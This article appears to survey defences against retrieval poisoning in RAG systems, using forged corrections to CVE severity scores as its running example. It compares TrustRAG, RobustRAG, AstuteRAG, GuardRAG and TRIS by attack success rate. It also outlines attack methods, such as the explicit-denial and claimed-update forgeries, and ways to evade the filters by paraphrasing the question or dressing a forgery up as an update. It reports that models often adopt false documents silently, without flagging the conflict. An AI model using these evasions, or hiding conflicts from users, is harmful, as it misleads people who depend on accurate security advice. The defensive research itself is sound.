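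*TrustRAG* (2025) first clusters the retrieved documents to remove a group of similar planted texts. The model then writes out its trained-in knowledge on the question, resolves conflicts between this and the remaining documents, and assesses the result. In the paper's own tests, conflict resolution was the most important step, and self-assessment helped most at a poisoning rate of 20%. A single planted document has no others to cluster with, so the later steps have to catch it, and they depend partly on the model's trained-in knowledge.

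*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which divides the k retrieved passages into groups of ω and has the model answer once from each group. If k′ of the passages are malicious, they can spoil at most k′ of the ⌈k/ω⌉ answers. The program counts how many answers contain each keyword and keeps the common ones, and the model writes a final answer from those keywords without seeing the passages. Because this limits the attacker's influence, Xiang and colleagues could prove for some questions that the answer would stay correct whatever the malicious passages contained. They proved this for 38% of the questions in RealtimeQA, a dataset about current news. Without an attack, RobustRAG answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for an undefended system.

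The guarantee requires useful genuine passages to outnumber malicious ones, but a new correction can also be in the minority. Suppose the retriever returned five documents just after Apache raised the score of CVE-2021-45046 from 3.7 to 9.0, and only Apache's notice gave the new score. With one document per group, "3.7" would occur in four answers and "9.0" in one, so the final prompt would probably contain only the outdated score. ReliabilityRAG, a related defence that keeps the largest set of documents with no contradictions among them, would presumably make the same mistake, because the four outdated documents agree on the score.

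AstuteRAG, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, treats the model's memory as another document.

1. Recall. The model writes passages from memory, by default no more than one, or none if it has nothing reliable to add.
2. Consolidation. The program labels each passage as coming from memory or from outside. The model groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict and drops irrelevant ones.
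3. Choice. The model proposes an answer for each group and picks the most reliable, considering where the passages came from, how many agree and how thorough they are. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) also lists the model's own confidence among the criteria.

If the model learned the old score, the recalled passage agrees with the outdated documents, not the correction. For most CVEs, the model should write nothing in the first step because it retains nothing about them from training. But ChatGPT readily wrote advisories for invented identifiers, so a model might well write a guess instead.

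### Results against a single planted document

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested these defences, along with rewording the question before the search, on six models. The table gives the success rate on Natural Questions of their explicit denial attack, in which the planted text names the true answer and calls that answer a mistake.

| Model | No defence | Reworded question | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
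|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 78% | 86% | 53% | 17% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 72% | 81% | 50% | 18% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 76% | 46% | 48% | 12% | 33% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79% | 64% | 18% | 41% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 55% | 19% | 36% | 15% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60% | 52% | 28% | 26% | 8% | 62% |

RobustRAG was the only defence that worked on every model. AstuteRAG did better on GPT-5.2, where it cut the rate from 69% to 8%, but it helped little on GPT-5 mini and not at all on DeepSeek. This may be because GPT-5.2 recalled the true answer more often or relied on it more, though nobody has tested this. Sceptical instructions helped the newer models a great deal but barely helped the two small open ones.

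The claimed update presents the true answer as out of date, which makes it more like a forged advisory. The next table averages the results for both attacks over all six models and all three question sets.

| Attack | No defence | Reworded question | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit denial | 76% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 18% | 47% |
| Claimed update | 74% | 71% | 42% | 61% | 20% | 39% |

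TrustRAG did much worse against the claimed update. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that checking a passage against the model's memory may not be enough when the passage itself explains the conflict. RobustRAG was weaker on HotpotQA than on average, and the denial still succeeded there in 42% of cases on Llama 3.1 8B. HotpotQA questions need facts from several articles, so perhaps no single genuine passage gave the model enough to produce the true answer.

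These tests can't show whether a defence would let a real correction through, because the document that disagreed with the others was always false. A program that deleted whichever document disagreed would have scored very well. The attack success rate counts a refusal or an unrelated wrong answer as a success for the defence. When Munir and colleagues ran a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded for only 1% of questions, but the system answered only 5% correctly. With a different threshold, in a smaller test of 30 questions, the attack succeeded for 3% and the system answered 67% correctly.

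RobustRAG also loses much of its advantage when the attacker plants more documents. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted five texts per question and gave each defence ten documents. With RobustRAG, attacks still succeeded 30% to 37% of the time on GPT-4o and 62% to 76% of the time on Llama 2 13B.

### GuardRAG and TRIS

Jiao and colleagues' own defence, GuardRAG, looks for planted documents that resemble one another. It retrieves ten documents instead of five, removes near-duplicates and clusters the rest by meaning. It then gives each cluster of three or more documents a score,

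S = r × log(n + 1) × 1/(σ + ε),

where r is the similarity between the question and the centre of the cluster, n is the number of documents in it, σ is their average distance from the centre, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The program deletes the cluster with the highest score. Against five planted texts from the black-box version of *PoisonedRAG*, the average attack success rate was between 0.8% and 8%, depending on the question set. Against five from the white-box version, it was between 5.7% and 16.2%. But one planted document cannot make up a cluster of three, so GuardRAG would usually leave it in the prompt, and Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method weakens when few planted texts are present.

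GuardRAG also removed up to 10% of genuine documents during attacks and 11.4% when there was no attack. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, the share removed rose to 35.6% and answer accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. A real correction to a famous vulnerability would probably look much like those paraphrases. After a vendor changes a score, databases, Linux distributions and scanner companies restate the change in their own words, producing many similar documents that are highly relevant to the question.

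*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a different filter, which removes texts whose wording is unusually hard to predict or too similar to the question. The similarity test might also remove a genuine advisory that repeats the CVE identifier from the question.

TRIS, the defence by Munir and colleagues, applies up to three checks.

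1. It converts the documents to vectors with a different model from the retriever's, clusters them and keeps the largest cluster.
2. It compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each document and drops documents that repeat it almost word for word.
3. A model answers the question from memory, summarises what each document claims and compares the two. It drops a document only if the contradiction is strong and there is no evidence of a legitimate update. If the model is unsure, the document stays.

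The first two checks cut the success rate of the original *PoisonedRAG* attack from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA. Most of the effect came from the second check, which an attacker can avoid by paraphrasing the question. Paraphrased attacks on Natural Questions succeeded 32% of the time against the first two checks and 15% against all three, but the third check takes 16 to 19 seconds per question. The system also needs a fairly large set of documents. With only five retrieved, the attack still succeeded in 85% to 93% of cases.

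Of these defences, TRIS comes closest to handling real corrections, because its third check makes an exception for updates. Munir and colleagues tested the check on 10 questions about events after the model's training cutoff, and it kept all 50 genuine documents. But the model knew nothing about those events and declined to judge, so it had no old answer for the documents to contradict, unlike a model that confidently remembers a score of 3.7. An attacker could also exploit the exception by presenting a planted text as an update, which the planted texts in these tests did not do.

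No study of these defences appears to report what share of genuine updates they reject. The studies usually check for side effects by measuring accuracy on ordinary questions, which doesn't separate corrections from other documents. GuardRAG's removal rates don't separate them either.

### When a defence does more good than harm

The missing number can decide whether a defence is worth having. Let a be the share of questions for which a planted correction reaches the system, and g the share for which a genuine one does. Let bp and bg be the shares of planted and genuine corrections that the defence blocks, Cp the cost of accepting a planted correction, and Cg the cost of missing a genuine one. The defence helps only if

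a × bp × Cp > g × bg × Cg.

This assumes that the model would otherwise follow every correction it reads, and that blocking one leaves the user with the earlier value. The table uses invented numbers for 100,000 questions. In every row, genuine corrections reach the system for 5% of questions, and the defence blocks 90% of planted corrections. One unit of harm is the harm done by missing one genuine correction.

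| Case | a | bg | Cp ÷ Cg | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare attacks | 0.1% | 10% | 1 | 90 | 500 | −410 |
| Rare attacks, more harmful | 0.1% | 10% | 10 | 900 | 500 | +400 |
| Frequent attacks | 1% | 10% | 1 | 900 | 500 | +400 |
| Rare attacks, more precise defence | 0.1% | 1% | 1 | 90 | 50 | +40 |

In the first case, a defence that stops nine forgeries in ten still makes the system worse. It blocks 590 corrections, of which 500, or 85%, are genuine. To break even it would have to block no more than

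bg = (0.001 × 0.9) / 0.05 = 1.8%

of genuine corrections. An experimenter who saw no wrongful rejections would need about 167 independent corrections to show with 95% confidence that a defence meets that limit (3/0.018). The 50 documents in the TRIS test would only rule out rates above about 6%, even if they had been corrections and independent of one another.

One remedy has been measured, though outside security. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between its memory and a document by comparing its confidence in each, the rate of wrongly accepted documents fell by 19 percentage points and the rate of wrongly rejected ones rose by 6.5. By those figures, the remedy is worthwhile unless missing a correct document does about three times as much harm as accepting a false one. But at least 30% of the documents in that test were false, and false documents would be far rarer in most advisory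 collections.

The harm from accepting a forgery or blocking a genuine correction depends on the vulnerability. Even when both leave the user with the same wrong score, the forgery may be worse on average, because whoever planted it may be planning to attack the systems it leaves unpatched. Some genuine corrections matter less. For example, missing one that narrows the list of affected versions mainly wastes effort. An operator can estimate g from the edit history of CVE records, but a is much harder to estimate.

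### Training for new values and auditing the answer

Tuning a model to prefer new values, as Zhou and colleagues did for CRVA-TGRAG, should lower bg but may also lower bp. They do not report a test with forged updates.

Adding training pairs in which the new value comes from a forgery and the old one is the better answer could help, but the examples would have to show where each notice came from. If forged and real notices have the same wording, the model can't distinguish them by their text. If the wording differs, the model might learn some accidental difference between the researchers' forgeries and real advisories, which an attacker could then avoid. The system would also have to supply the same source information reliably in use.

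Auditing the finished answer doesn't solve the problem either. LEA estimates how much of an answer comes from the retrieved text. On held-out cases, Fayyazi and colleagues used it to separate answers written with the correct record from those written with a generic text or none, with 93% to 97% accuracy depending on the model. But when they supplied another vulnerability's record, the scores closely resembled those for the right one. An answer copied from a planted advisory would likewise appear well supported. LEA could be more useful for finding answers that ignored a correction, if the operator already knew the correction was genuine.

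### Choosing the source before the model reads anything

A forged correction works by getting the model to accept it, so one response is to have ordinary code choose the source instead of the model. The code could do this in four steps.

1. Find the CVE identifier, or the product and version, in the user's question.
2. Fetch the CVE record and the vendor's advisory directly from their publishers.
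3. For each fact, pick a value by a fixed rule, such as the vendor's latest revision for the fixed version and CISA's catalogue for exploitation status.
4. Give the model the chosen values with their sources and dates, and have it write the answer.

The forged notice about the fictional Quillmere server would fail at the second step, because it names Quillmere's security team as its source but the program did not fetch it from Quillmere. Better wording wouldn't help the attacker, who would have to compromise the publisher's systems or the connection to them. The program must also take dates from the publisher's revision history, because an attacker can write any date in the document itself. Xiang and colleagues go further and refuse to rely on timestamps at all, because attackers can manipulate them.

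The system from *ProveRAG* (Fayyazi, Hoyos Trueba and colleagues, 2025) is a partial example. For each vulnerability, it retrieves the NVD entry, then the matching entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of flaw, and then the pages that the NVD entry links to. A language model decides whether each page is relevant and summarises it. The same model then writes the answer and checks it against the sources, quoting the evidence.

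The order of sources is fixed, but the system has no rule for choosing between sources that disagree or between an old revision and a new one, so those choices are left to the model. It also follows links to pages outside the official databases, which in one example included a GitHub user's repository. The final check compares the answer with text from the same sources, so a false statement in one of them could pass.

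The first objection to relying on official records concerns their coverage. Fayyazi and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on 482 critical vulnerabilities from 2024 and had the model grade its own answers for accuracy.

| Sources and method | How an attacker exploits the flaw | How to mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 11% | 6% |
| Extracts from the NVD | 99% | 29% |
| Extracts from the NVD and CWE | 99% | 54% |
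| Extracts from the NVD, CWE and linked pages | 98% | 47% |
| Full ProveRAG system with summaries | 95% | 80% |
| The same with Aqua's database | 99% | 97% |

The NVD had enough information to describe an attack but not to advise on what to do about it. The best results required a database from Aqua, a security company. (The last two rows also used more evidence for grading, so they are not exactly comparable with the others.) An operator who allows only official records would lose useful advice. One who adds a company's database has to decide how far to trust it, but that is one decision per publisher, which a person can review, rather than one per document.

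Delay is a more serious objection for new vulnerabilities. Fayyazi and colleagues point out that manual analysis slows the NVD down. For CVE-2021-45046, a program that accepted only the NVD's score would have kept 3.7 after Apache had published 9.0. Consulting the vendor first for its own products reduces the delay, but researchers sometimes show that a fix is incomplete before the vendor says so.

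Official records also contain mistakes, such as those about Log4j 2.15.0, and a fixed rule would repeat them every time. The program could at least compare the official sources and report when they differ, and it could show unofficial warnings separately, labelled as unconfirmed. No published study appears to have tested this design against both planted and genuine corrections.

### Telling the user about the conflict

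A system that cannot settle a conflict can still report it. If it shows both scores with their sources and dates, a user can check the vendor's page, so a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve instead of causing a missed correction. In the first invented case above, suppose the defence flags the 590 corrections instead of blocking them, and count each check as a twentieth of the harm of missing a genuine correction. The checks then add 29.5 units of harm and prevent 90, so a net loss of 410 becomes a net benefit of about 60. This assumes that users always find the right answer, but they may start to ignore warnings when 85% of them concern genuine corrections.

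Current models often don't report conflicts on their own. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They took questions on health, psychology and economics and kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, they had a language model write a document supporting a plausible wrong answer, and they also used two existing sets of conflicts. None of the questions were about cybersecurity.

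In a multiple-choice test with a short justification, the models flagged only about a third of the conflicts. Luo and colleagues distinguish two ways of accepting the false document. In silent adoption, which was more common, the model follows the document without mentioning any conflict. In flagged adoption, it points out the conflict but still gives the document's answer. Flagged adoption occurred most with Gemini and Qwen. It warns a user who reads the whole response, but a program that extracts only the final answer would lose the warning.

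Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning, which chat products often hide, than in the justification given to the user. Claude mentioned it more often in the justification. Every model kept the correct answer more often when it flagged the conflict, but the test doesn't show that flagging was the cause. Both may be more likely when the false document is easy to recognise.

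The researchers then put the documents into realistic requests. They varied the format from a casual social-media post to a scientific article, and the stakes from a personal blog or notes to material such as an official leaflet. Only Claude's willingness to do the task changed much with format, and it complied less often when the document looked more authoritative. In all five models, more formal documents made it harder to tell which statements came from the document and which from the model. Advisories are formal, so a planted one could be harder for a user to trace.

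Higher stakes made only Claude and GPT-5.4 comply less often, and hardly changed the rate of flagging. Plausibility had a much larger effect. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. A false version number or severity score can be entirely plausible, so conflicts over advisories may be among those that models are least likely to mention.

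The models also occasionally flagged a conflict when the document was correct. In a security assistant, this would cast doubt on a real correction. Luo and colleagues used no system prompt, so an instruction to report conflicts might improve on these results. But it couldn't help with most CVEs, because the model has no trained-in knowledge of them for a document to contradict. A program could compare the scores and version numbers in the retrieved documents and display any disagreement directly, regardless of what the model remembers or reports.
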